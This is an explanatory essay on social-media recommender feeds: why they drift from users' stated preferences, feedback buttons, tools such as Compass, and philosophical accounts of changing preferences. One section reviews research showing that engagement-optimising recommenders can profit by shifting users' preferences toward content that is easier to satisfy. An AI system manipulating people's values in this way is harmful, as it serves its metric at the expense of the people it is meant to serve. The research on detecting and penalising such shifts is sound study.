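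For each "See More" preference, Compass checks what share of the videos the user watched in the past 48 hours matched it. If the share is below 6%, Compass writes search queries, finds suitable videos, and plays and likes them in a background tab. For example, if Alice watched 200 videos in two days, Compass would do this if fewer than 12 matched her science preference. YouTube's software treats the simulated activity as hers and may start to recommend more science. This can affect the retrieval stage, which sliders on a finished feed cannot do.

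YouTube may respond slowly or not at all, so Compass can also change the feed directly. If simulation has too little effect, Compass inserts a matching video when Alice swipes. For "Avoid" preferences, it deletes matching videos from the page before they appear. These changes take effect immediately, but they affect only what she sees in her browser. YouTube's predictions about her stay the same until her behaviour, real or simulated, changes them.

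No experiment has separated the effect of simulated viewing from that of inserting videos, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the better-matched feeds in the field study.

All of these actions depend on correctly matching videos to preferences. Of the 408 labelled pairs in Barua and colleagues' matching test, 92 were real matches. The software, using a rubric and no example videos, flagged 68 pairs as matches. It was right about 54 of them and missed the other 38 real matches.

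The effects of these mistakes depend on the preference. If Compass fails to recognise a game clip, Alice sees something she wanted to avoid, but she can tell that something went wrong. If it mistakes a science clip for a game clip, the clip disappears and she never finds out. If it fails to recognise science clips she has already watched, it may show her more science when she has had plenty.

The researchers also compared this quick method, which measures the similarity between lists of numbers, with asking a language model about each pair. The language model's F1 score was 0.753, compared with 0.675 for the quick method with a rubric and 0.792 for the quick method with the preference's title and two example videos. But the researchers chose the quick method's matching threshold to get the best score on these same 408 pairs, an advantage the language model didn't have. This makes the quick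 method look somewhat better than it would on new videos.

Barua and colleagues say that their matching may miss preferences about a video's style or intent, which some participants wanted to express. Compass works from text and still images, which may reveal little about a video's pacing or tone of voice, so it can recognise a science clip more easily than a calm one.

### Asking for half of each

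None of these systems can reliably give Alice a feed that is half science and half history, because they score each post independently of the rest of the feed.

Suppose all the science clips score 0.9, all the history clips score 0.8, and the feed has room for ten clips. All ten will be science. If Alice raises the weight on history until those clips score 1.0, all ten will be history. Real scores vary more, so she would usually get some mixture, but she could not rely on getting an even split.

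This problem affects each route. Carroll and colleagues leave such requests to future work. Kolluri and colleagues dropped "Diversity of Content" from their library because nobody can judge it from one post. One Compass user expected to see all their preferences about equally and was disappointed. Compass tries to keep each preference above 6% but does not otherwise balance them.

The simplest solution is to rank the science and history clips separately and take one from each list in turn. Platforms already use some rules that depend on the rest of the feed. X, for example, lowers the score of a second post by the same author. This quota would be a stronger rule of the same kind, but it would need enough clips on both topics, and somebody would have to decide which list should include a clip about the history of science.

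Alice would also have to decide whether she wants half of the clips or half of her viewing time to go to science. Suppose she asks for half science and half games, and watches each science clip for 15 seconds and each game clip for 50. With equal numbers of clips, she would spend 77% of her time on games. To divide her time equally, the feed would have to show her ten science clips for every three game clips. To find that ratio, it would need to predict how long she will watch each clip, which is the same kind of prediction that put game clips at the top of her feed.

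## Why feeds slide back, and the effort of correcting them

Even if Alice's feed matches her request on Monday, feed drift may fill it with games again by Friday, because she watches clips far more often than she says what she wants.

### A few clicks against hundreds of views

Say Alice sees 20 game clips in an evening. She is tired, so she watches 15 of them to the end, then gets annoyed with herself and presses "not interested" on one. The platform now has 15 signs that she likes game clips and one that she doesn't. The next day it predicts longer viewing times for game clips and shows her 25 of them. She has more chances to give in, and the platform records more views when she does. Meanwhile, science clips that drop out of the feed can't get any views.

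A heavy negative weight on "not interested", like X's, may not break this loop. Alice rarely presses the button, so the predicted probability that she will press it stays low.

Viewing can reshape a feed quickly, even without likes or follows. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested this on TikTok with automated accounts. Each account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking made up 44.5% of the 200 videos, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%.

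### Giving up a clip now for a better feed later

Alice could break the loop by refusing to watch game clips, but each time she refuses, she misses something she would have enjoyed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses game theory to work out when this sacrifice is worth it.

Like the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, this one splits a user's decisions between a deliberate System 2 and an impulsive System 1. System 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and System 1 decides for how long. Items come in two kinds, and the tempting kind, *a*, holds everyone's attention for longer than the other kind, *b*. Some users also find *a* more rewarding, but others, like Alice, get more out of *b*. For her, *a* is game clips and *b* is science.

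The algorithm maximises engagement, but it has to estimate which kind of user it is serving. It starts from how common each kind is, then updates the estimate after each item according to whether the user engaged. If Alice engages with everything, showing her science would not increase engagement, because games hold her attention for longer.

Other users' tastes affect how hard Alice has to work. If enough users share her tastes and would often refuse games, the algorithm does best by offering science from the start. If most users prefer games, it starts with games, and Alice has to show that her tastes are different.

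Other people's behaviour can cause this problem on real platforms too, because many recommenders predict what one person will like from what similar people liked. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, trained a recommender on users' reading records from the book site Goodreads. The recommender mostly suggested popular books, even to readers who preferred niche ones.

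In this harder case, Alice has two options. She can watch the game clips and get a reward of *r(a)* every time. Or she can refuse once, get nothing, and receive *r(b)* every time after that. The model also assumes that people care less about later rewards, so each step into the future multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number below 1. Refusing is the better option if:

γ · r(b) / (1 − γ) > r(a) / (1 − γ)

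This simplifies to γ > r(a)/r(b). Shirali restates it in terms of the user's *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many interactions ahead she takes into account:

1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

Suppose a science clip is worth 1 to Alice and a game clip is worth 0.9. The right-hand side is 1/0.1, so her horizon has to be longer than 10 interactions. She loses 0.9 now by refusing a game clip and gains 0.1 in each later interaction, so she needs nine more interactions to break even. If she doesn't look that far ahead, she keeps watching games, and the feed keeps showing them.

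### What a button changes in the model

Now suppose the platform adds a "not interested" button, and pressing it takes Alice 0.05 units of effort. The algorithm can then identify what kind of user she is, so she no longer has to refuse games completely. She only has to engage with them rarely enough that science brings the platform more viewing time. If games hold her attention twice as long as science, she can engage with just under half of them.

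When she presses the button, then, she can expect a reward of about half of 0.9, minus 0.05 for the click, which is 0.40. She gives up 0.5 instead of 0.9, and earns that back in five more interactions. Shirali's formula for the horizon, with *c* for the cost of the click and *q* for the viewing time of *b* divided by that of *a*, gives the same answer:

(r(b) − (q · r(a) − c)) / (r(b) − r(a)) = (1 − (0.45 − 0.05)) / 0.1 = 6

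If the click took no effort, the horizon would be 5.5. Most of the improvement therefore comes from giving Alice a separate way to object, and making the click effortless adds little.

The table below repeats the calculation for game clips of different value to her.

| Value of a game clip (science = 1) | Horizon needed if she can only refuse | Horizon needed with a button costing 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
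| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 55.5 |

Alice needs the most foresight when she values game clips almost as much as science, which is also when she has the least to gain from changing her feed. If game clips were worth nothing to her, she would refuse them immediately. The model is therefore a better explanation of why people put up with a slightly worse feed than of why they keep watching things they regret.

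It also assumes that users know how rewarding each kind of item is for them, and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how each kind of user behaves, so it interprets a refusal or click correctly. Shirali acknowledges both of these large assumptions. On a real platform, Alice might skip a clip because she has already seen it or because her phone rang. If the algorithm needed three refusals to infer her preference, and she got no reward in the meantime, the horizon in the first example would rise from 10 to nearly 30.

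An "interaction" in the model can also be much longer than one clip. Shirali gives the example of someone who chooses a song and then lets the next ones play automatically. Everything up to the next deliberate choice counts as a single interaction. In a feed that autoplays, ten interactions could be ten long stretches of viewing.

### Do the buttons work?

The model treats a click as a clear message. Two teams tested YouTube's response to such clicks in 2022 and got very different results for the same button.

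For the Mozilla Foundation report *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) used a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none in the control group, and the extension assigned people to these groups at random. The analysis covered 22,722 volunteers, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. Research assistants judged whether YouTube's later recommendations were too similar to the rejected videos.

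Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used 139 automated accounts in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the political right or antitheism. Most then repeated one action up to 40 times to try to get rid of the topic, while a control group only refreshed the homepage.

| Feedback | Similar recommendations prevented (Mozilla's volunteers) | Average fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu's automated accounts) |
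|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |

The automated accounts' persistence probably explains much of the difference. They pressed "not interested" on one video after another on the same topic, and watched nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers could press the button once and go back to their usual viewing, which might have included similar videos. This would fit the loop described above, in which a few clicks compete with a lot of watching. But the studies also measured different things, and neither compared occasional clicks with persistent ones.

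Mozilla's percentages come from pairs of videos that were especially likely to be similar. Mozilla estimated that only about 2.3% of all recommendations shown to the control group were too similar to a rejected video. It also accepts that one click should not necessarily suppress a whole topic permanently. A YouTube spokeswoman quoted in the Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds* said that the controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers.

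The effect of feedback also depends on where recommendations appear. In Liu and colleagues' audit, no action significantly reduced the topic among the videos listed beside the one playing. Mozilla also found weaker effects there, and suggests that YouTube relies less on feedback when it already knows what someone is watching. Alice could clear games from her homepage, then open one game clip and see a column of others beside it.

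### When an account starts watching again

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether feedback lasts. They copied the viewing history of their TikTok accounts to new ones, so that several accounts started from the same point. Over the next 200 videos, some accounts skipped everything, including videos on the topic they had previously watched. Others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested".

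In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that used the button. The button had a strong effect even though accounts had watched the videos before pressing it. The researchers then ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten of the 15 runs.

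Some accounts then stopped objecting and went back to watching the topic for another 200 videos. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if such an account was shown significantly more of the topic than a matching account that kept objecting. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the button. An explicit objection seems to hold up better than a change in viewing habits, but renewed viewing can still override it.

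These accounts never found a new interest to replace the old one, as a person might, and they objected to every video on the topic, which few people would have the patience to do. TikTok may also treat them differently from real users. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and got substantially different results. Data obtained from TikTok under European privacy law suggested that, in some tests, its recommender might not have counted explicit actions such as likes.

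### Finding the button, and seeing what it did

Many people never give this feedback because they don't know they can. Liu and colleagues also surveyed American adults who use YouTube, and estimate that 44% did not know about the "Not interested" button and only 35% knew about "Don't recommend channel". Among people who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to remove them. On TikTok, users can find the same option in the share menu or by long-pressing the video.

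Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, found similar problems on Facebook. They showed 75 people a list of 35 settings, 24 real and 11 invented, and asked which ones existed. About half did no better than chance. People who spent more time on Facebook were more confident in their answers but no more accurate.

The researchers then asked 36 people to find six settings, including one that would put a friend's posts higher in the feed. Everyone struggled with at least one. Many followed a familiar word to the wrong page, for example by looking under "Events" for a way to turn off birthday notifications. But when the researchers took them through the settings, 94% changed something. Having a researcher beside them may have encouraged this, and some of the settings had nothing to do with ranking. Even so, people who leave their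 settings alone are not necessarily happy with them.

People seem to give more feedback when doing so is easier. Those who saw Mozilla's one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, against 37 for those who had only YouTube's own controls. This difference was not statistically significant, because a few very active users made it too uncertain. Among people who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23, and that difference was significant. These volunteers had installed software to study their recommendations, and even they objected to only about one video in 20.

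Alice also needs to see whether the click worked, or she has no reason to make another. *A Necessary Evil* (2026), a study of how teenagers understand social media settings, describes earlier research on Instagram's "Not Interested" option. Users had different ideas about what the option would affect and struggled to connect later changes in their feeds to anything they had done.

In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), people were more satisfied with a feed that had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 762 people browsing a Twitter feed and found a much smaller effect. A platform therefore can't learn much about whether a control works by asking people if they like it.

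### Training a feed on purpose

Some people change how they watch or listen instead of using the buttons. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, studied this with 750 people and a music player built for the experiment. They told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. After a warm-up, they told one group that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes, told another that it mainly used listening time, and gave a third no such information.

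People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered most. The player worked the same way for everyone, so the difference came from what people believed about it.

Participants who expected recommendations also skipped about three more songs within five seconds and gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not. Cen and colleagues think they were giving up some enjoyment to provide more feedback. Shirali's model describes this kind of investment, although these participants only had to look ahead to the end of a short experiment. Nearly half of all participants said they did something similar on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so that the algorithm wouldn't show them too much of them, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

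*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, published a year earlier, had predicted that such behaviour would be "relatively limited". It also argued that people would have less reason to manipulate a recommender if they could tell it directly what they wanted. The experiment counts against the first prediction but did not test the second, because participants had no way to describe their tastes to the recommender in words.

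People can also train a feed badly because they misunderstand how it works. Participants who expected recommendations gave more likes and dislikes regardless of what the researchers had told them, but they did not make their listening times more varied. Cen and colleagues infer that people generally assume likes count for more than time. On TikTok, however, the repeated audits found that watching had the strongest effect. If Alice likes every science clip but still watches the game clips to the end, she may be putting her effort into the weaker signal.

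This behaviour makes engagement signals harder to interpret. When Alice skips a funny game clip to keep her feed tidy, the platform may treat the skip as a sign that she didn't find it funny. Her revealed preference then depends partly on how she thinks the algorithm works, and may also depend on what she wants other people to see. In a survey of 100 people by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 said they had interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds.

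### Leaving the correction to software

Software can take over much of this work. Compass, for example, checks how much of Alice's recent viewing matched her request and steers YouTube back if the share falls too low. She doesn't have to notice the drift, find a button or guess which signals count. She also doesn't have to resist game clips on the evenings when she is least able to. Shirali's model can't be used to estimate the size of this last benefit, because it assumes that people stick to the strategy they choose.

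The software may keep enforcing a request that Alice no longer stands by, because a correction strong enough to withstand a lapse can also withstand a change of mind. The TikTok experiment shows why this is hard to avoid. The automated accounts had no preferences, so "relapse" is only one way to describe their return to cooking videos. Someone who returned to them in a moment of weakness would want TikTok to ignore it, but someone who had taken up cooking would want TikTok to respond. For the second person, the ten runs in which the button's effect held would be the failures.

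Automatic correction can also hide the evidence that a request is out of date. If the software removes every game clip, Alice can't watch one and discover that she now enjoys them. If it plays science clips in a background tab, YouTube will record an interest in science whether or not she still has one. She may notice that the feed has become dull without knowing that an instruction from three months ago is the cause.

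Alice's requests could expire after a while, but if she didn't notice, the feed would slide back. Facebook once had a setting that put the newest posts first but later switched itself back to the ranked feed. Hsu and colleagues cite a study in which people who had chosen this setting didn't know that it would revert. Asking Alice before a request expires would be better, though it would interrupt her once more. The software could also let an occasional game clip through, but her viewing alone wouldn't show whether she had changed her mind.

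## When a user's goals change, and when the feed has changed them

Three months after asking for more science, Alice spends a week watching mostly game clips. She may be giving in to them when she is tired and regretting it afterwards. She may be ill and want something silly until she feels better. Or she may have started learning to design games, in which case her old request is out of date.

Each explanation calls for a different feed, but her viewing history could look the same in all three cases.

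### Four ways to respond

A system can ask Alice what she wants, let her request expire, give more weight to what she watched recently, or keep a dated list of requests that she can pause, edit and restore.

| Response | If she has lapsed | If she is in a passing mood | If she has changed her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her | She can say she still wants science | She can ask for games for a week | She can replace the request |
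| Let the request expire | Games take over once it ends | Games may stay after she recovers | The feed adapts, but only on the expiry date |
| Weight recent viewing | The feed reinforces the lapse | The feed suits her now but is slow to switch back | The feed adapts without any effort from her |
| Keep an editable list | Science stays | She has to pause the request and restore it later | Nothing changes until she remembers to edit it |

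A tool can tell the three cases apart only by asking the user, but questions take up her attention, and Compass users swiped past most of the prompts they saw. Her answer may also depend on when the tool asks.

A system that gives more weight to recent viewing has to set how quickly older views lose weight. Suppose Alice has watched the same number of clips every day for years, and the system halves the weight of each view every seven days. Her week of game clips then makes up half of the evidence about her tastes. If the weight halves every 30 days, the same week makes up only 15%. The faster setting would respond well to a change of mind but overreact to a week in bed. The slower one would be less affected by the week in bed but would take longer to adjust when she changed her mind.

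Some models try to follow where a person's tastes are heading. *MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) split the review histories of 99,355 Amazon customers into months, then predicted each customer's next product from their current interests, the direction of recent change and a forecast of the following month. It ranked products about as well as the best existing method, scoring 0.0643 against 0.0641 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Removing the parts that tracked change made less than 2% difference. The design also assumes that tastes keep moving the same way, which is wrong for someone whose interests are seasonal.

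The four responses work better together. The system could use a change in Alice's recent viewing to decide when to ask her a question, rather than what to show her. It could then save her answer in the list, with a date, so that she could restore her old request if the mood passed.

### Noticing a change without being told

Alice would have to answer fewer questions if software could infer from other evidence that her preferences had changed. For example, she might tell an AI assistant that she had enrolled on a game design course. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can make this kind of inference. It concerns months of conversation with a personal assistant rather than a social media feed, but the problem is similar.

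Language models simulated 360 users, each with six months of conversations. A simulated user first expresses a preference. In some cases, a life event then changes it, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. Later conversations sometimes express the new preference. At the end, the model being tested chooses which of five replies suits the user now. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

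One simulated user, who runs a restaurant, asks for comfort after a break-up and says she likes stories and imagery. After several events, including a fire at the restaurant, she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. Later, she asks for a confidence boost because she is nervous about a radio debate. The correct reply is a three-step plan for the next day, and the outdated one is a story about walking to City Hall.

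The main test had 4,245 questions and covered 25 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Scores were this low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models, four of them among the 25, had all got wrong without seeing the conversations. This removed questions with an obvious answer.

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the averages were close, at 25.1% and 27.9%. When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their mistakes were spread evenly. The models therefore tend to apply outdated preferences, but they were nearly as bad at applying preferences that had never changed.

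Li and colleagues also tested two newer models on 200 of the questions about changed preferences, with different amounts of help.

| What the model saw | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| All the conversations | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

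Removing irrelevant conversations did not help, so the models were not simply losing the evidence in a long history. They did much better when the user stated the change in one sentence, which is a good argument for asking users what has changed. The result for notes suggests that if a language model writes an editable list of preferences, it may leave out the evidence that a preference has changed.

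The right answers are uncertain, because a language model invented both the events and their effects. On a sample of 60 questions, the researchers showed three people the old preference and what the user had said about the event. Most of the three picked the intended new preference on 87% of the questions. Even people can't always infer from a career change or a fire what someone will want next.

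### How often do real events change preferences?

To make the simulated users realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks, participants described a new experience they were planning and used a seven-point scale to rate six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again two weeks later.

After 17.5% of the 470 events in the main analysis, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. With a threshold of two points, the share rose to 46%. A system that questioned Alice after every new experience would therefore find a large change less than one time in five, but smaller changes often.

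These figures don't show how much the events mattered, because people's ratings vary from day to day and the analysis has no comparison with fortnights when nothing new happened. Most participants were young, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, so other people might change more or less.

The participants also predicted their own future ratings, which will let researchers test for *projection bias*, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's current ones. If Alice has this bias, she will set her requests to expire too late.

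### Inferring why someone is watching

A system could also try to infer why Alice watches game clips. If she watches them whenever she abandons a half-written report, she may be using them to avoid work. If she moves between game clips and programming tutorials, she has more likely found a new interest.

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that makes inferences of this kind from screenshots of a person's computer. A language model first records observations, such as which programs the person used and what they wrote. A second model groups observations that form a pattern or seem to conflict, then proposes a motive for each group. The same observation can belong to several groups. The software repeats the process on the motives it inferred for each day, to find ones that recur across days. A recurring motive is more likely to be lasting than one that appears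 only once, which may reflect a mood.

Nine people let the software observe them for at least four days, then rated the motives it inferred on a scale from −3 to 3. They also rated statements from an earlier system that mostly reported facts about them. They agreed more strongly that the inferred motives revealed "something important about who I am" (1.17 against −0.37). They rated the motives as slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), but this difference could be due to chance.

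In a second study, 12 other people rated things that an AI agent offered to do for them. When the agent used the inferred motives, people thought its suggestions met their underlying needs better (4.60 versus 3.84 on a seven-point scale). They rated the suggestions as equally useful for the immediate task with or without the motives. Zhao and colleagues suggest that feeds could use motives too, for example by showing fewer boastful posts to someone who tends to compare themselves with others.

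These ratings are weak evidence that the motives were correct. People often recognise themselves in statements that would fit almost anyone, and some participants praised the software for showing them things they had never put into words. The researchers could check those things only against the participants' own opinions.

Some conclusions were clearly wrong. The software had data on one student only from spring break, and she said the results described who she was "at that moment" but not in general. One man's results listed cooking with friends as an obstacle to his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but didn't think this was a problem. Even if we knew why Alice watches game clips, we still wouldn't know whether she should watch fewer of them.

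### Estimating how a feed will change people

So far, Alice's preferences have changed for reasons outside the feed. But a month of game clips in her feed could give her a taste for games that she would not otherwise have acquired. This is called an *induced preference shift*. If the system then followed her new preference, it would be responding to its own influence on her.

Before CTRL-Rec, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate these shifts before a platform launches a new ranking system. The method has three steps:

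1. **Learn how preferences move.** A model studies past records of what people saw and what they chose. It estimates their preferences at each point, on the assumption that people are more likely to choose items they value more.
2. **Simulate the new system.** The model predicts which of the new system's recommendations each person would choose, updates its estimate of their preferences, and repeats this for later recommendations.
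3. **Compare the result with a safer path.** The researchers used two comparisons. One was the person's initial preferences. The other was the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which the researchers call "natural" shifts.

The platform can then train its ranking system to maximise a total that includes both comparisons:

r(uₜ) + ν₁ · r(u₀) + ν₂ · r(uₜⁿᵃᵗ)

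Here *r* is the value of the chosen item according to the person's preferences at that time (*uₜ*), their initial preferences (*u₀*) or their natural preferences (*uₜⁿᵃᵗ*). The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two count. If Alice comes to love game clips only because the feed pushed them, those clips score well on the first term and badly on the others.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated people. The table shows the total value of the items those people chose, measured by each set of preferences.

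| Judged by | System that looks one step ahead | System that looks further ahead | The same, with the added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system got the most engagement by moving people towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Their eventual choices had no value when judged by their initial preferences. The added terms prevented most of this but cut engagement by about 30%.

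These results used the simulated people's true preferences, which a platform would never have. When the researchers used estimates instead, the safer system still ranked higher, but the riskier one looked much better than it was, with an estimated combined score of 7.17 compared with a true score of 3.36.

The simulation shows that the method can work, but it doesn't show that real feeds change people this much. The researchers designed the simulated people so that changing their preferences would be rewarded, and they note that nobody had yet measured how often such harmful influence happens in practice.

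The choice of a "natural" path is also debatable. If most clips on a platform are about games, random recommendations would mostly show Alice gaming clips. The method would also penalise a feed for introducing her to history, even if she was delighted to have found it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the method will discourage some harmless or welcome changes.

### Which Alice should the feed please?

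Knowing exactly how Alice's preferences will change would not settle what to show her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out this problem mathematically. A *reward function* gives a number for how good an outcome is. Most AI systems treat a person's reward function as fixed. In the paper's model, it depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ.

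There are then several ways to add up the value of a feed over time:

- **Earlier self:** Σ R(θ₀), which judges every month by what Alice wanted at the start.
- **Current self:** Σ R(θₜ), which judges each month by what she wants in that month.
- **Later self:** Σ R(θ_H), which judges every month by what she wants at the end.

Suppose Alice loves science in the first month and history in the second, whatever the feed shows her. Each month, her favourite subject is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 4. The table gives the total value of each possible feed.

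| Feed over two months | Earlier self | Current self | Later self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, then science | **20** | 14 | 8 |
| Science, then history | 14 | **20** | 14 |
| History, then history | 8 | 14 | **20** |
| History, then science | 14 | 8 | 14 |

Each standard leads to a different feed. Alice's earlier self wants science throughout, while her later self wishes she had started history sooner. Judging by her current self seems the most sensible here, because she then gets what she wants each month.

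It looks less sensible if the feed can change Alice's goals. Suppose she will keep loving science unless the feed shows her games for the first month, which would make her a keen gamer. As a science lover, she values a month of science at 6 and a month of games at 2. As a gamer, she would value a month of science at 0 and a month of games at 12.

Two months of science are worth 12 by any standard, because her preferences don't change. Two months of games are worth 4 to her earlier self, 2 + 12 = 14 if her current self judges each month, and 24 to her later self. Turning her into a gamer now scores higher than science by both the current-self and later-self standards. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems trained to maximise engagement over a long period implicitly use the current-self standard, because they count each click as it happens.

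A shorter planning period would help in this example. A system that looked only one month ahead would choose science, because 6 is more than 2. More generally, Carroll and colleagues consider a simple class of cases in which a person can change once and never change back. They prove that if the change raises the person's average reward in the long run, a system that looks far enough ahead will do best by causing it.

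But planning further ahead can also prevent harm. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but damages people's trust in the feed later, so only a system that optimizes over a longer period has an incentive to avoid it. Whatever the planning period, the system still has some incentive to influence people.

Always following the earlier self also causes problems. If Alice joined the platform during a gaming phase, the feed would keep steering her back to games after she had grown out of them. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". The earlier self can also favour a change that the later self dislikes. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike the life once he has it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

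Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. The most cautious allows only actions that leave the person at least as well off as they would be without the system, according to every self they might become. This protects all of Alice's possible selves, but when they disagree strongly, the only permitted action may be to do nothing. Each of the eight either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful.

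The numbers in these examples also rest on an unstated assumption that a point of enjoyment is worth the same to Alice the gamer as to Alice the science lover, and it is not clear how anyone could check that. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose goals are changing.

### Wanting to want something

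Their model lets Alice say how much she values science and games, but not how she would feel about becoming a gamer. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a well-known way to express that. He distinguished *first-order desires*, such as wanting to watch a game clip, from *second-order desires*, which are desires about one's own desires. If Alice wishes that game clips didn't tempt her, she has a second-order desire. Asking for more science doesn't by itself express one, since she might enjoy both and just want a change.

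Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who wants the drug but wishes not to want it. When the addict takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt describes him as a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". In this account, people act against their own will when they act on a desire they don't endorse. Two people can therefore watch the same clips for the same length of time, with only one of them acting against their will.

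In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) applies this idea to feeds as part of an account of authenticity, or being true to oneself. One part of authenticity is *volitional alignment*, which means acting on desires one endorses. Brown argues that feeds work against it because they rely on behaviour that is weak evidence of what people endorse.

The other part is *self-understanding*. People need to know which desires they endorse, and Brown thinks feeds can help with this. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian and bisexual characters. The recommendations led her to ask whether she was bisexual, though they did not settle the question for her.

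The two parts can conflict. If House had controlled her recommendations tightly, she might never have seen the ones that made her think. Similarly, a feed that showed Alice only science could stop her from discovering history. Brown suggests that tools should tell people what the system has detected about them and ask whether they want more of it. This would let Alice learn from her behaviour without it automatically determining her feed.

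### Choosing for a person who will change

Second-order desires change too. After a year of game clips, Alice might be glad that she loves games, and her current desires would then be perfectly aligned with each other. Frankfurt's distinction alone is not enough to determine whether the feed benefited her.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has studied how to make decisions for people whose values will change. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew notes that values can change gradually or suddenly, and from within or from outside. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2019) proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like a group that has to make a joint decision. Each self's values get a weight, and the best option has the highest weighted average.

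In the example where the feed can turn Alice into a gamer, two months of science score 12 with both her earlier and later selves. Two months of games score 4 with the earlier self and 24 with the later one. If the earlier self has a weight of *w*, the average for games is:

4w + 24(1 − w) = 24 − 20w

Science does better only if *w* is more than 0.6. The feed should therefore leave Alice as she is if her earlier self gets more than 60% of the weight, and change her if it gets less. The formula makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose the weight.

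A simpler approach is to ask people afterwards whether they are happy with the result. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for *nudges*, which are changes to how options are presented that steer people without removing any options. In their view, a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a problem with this test, which is that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. A feed that turned Alice into a gamer could pass the test for the same reason, so a high satisfaction score would not show that it had served her well.

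### Reflection can be wrong

Tools that help people reflect assume that reflection is a good guide, but people can think hard and still reach the wrong conclusion. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and she starts to avoid her family. But the posts appear because of the neighbourhood she lives in, so the conservative side she has tried to overcome may not exist.

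Brown proposes giving people better information. If Farah had known that the posts reflected her location, she would not have drawn that conclusion. An explanation such as "people like you enjoyed this" would not be enough, because she would need to know how those people were like her. Current technology often cannot explain complex ranking systems this clearly.

People can also correct a mistaken conclusion by thinking about it again or talking to someone who knows them well. The man whose software criticised his cooking briefly wondered whether he had a problem, then decided he didn't. That is a reason to make reflective preferences easy to revise, but not to trust behaviour instead, since behaviour can mislead a system about Farah just as easily.

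### The tool can shape the answer

A tool that prompts reflection can also influence what people conclude, just as leading examples can in an interview. Brown accepts that people sometimes form a preference only when somebody asks about it. An unhappy lawyer might first realise she wants to be a painter when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law.

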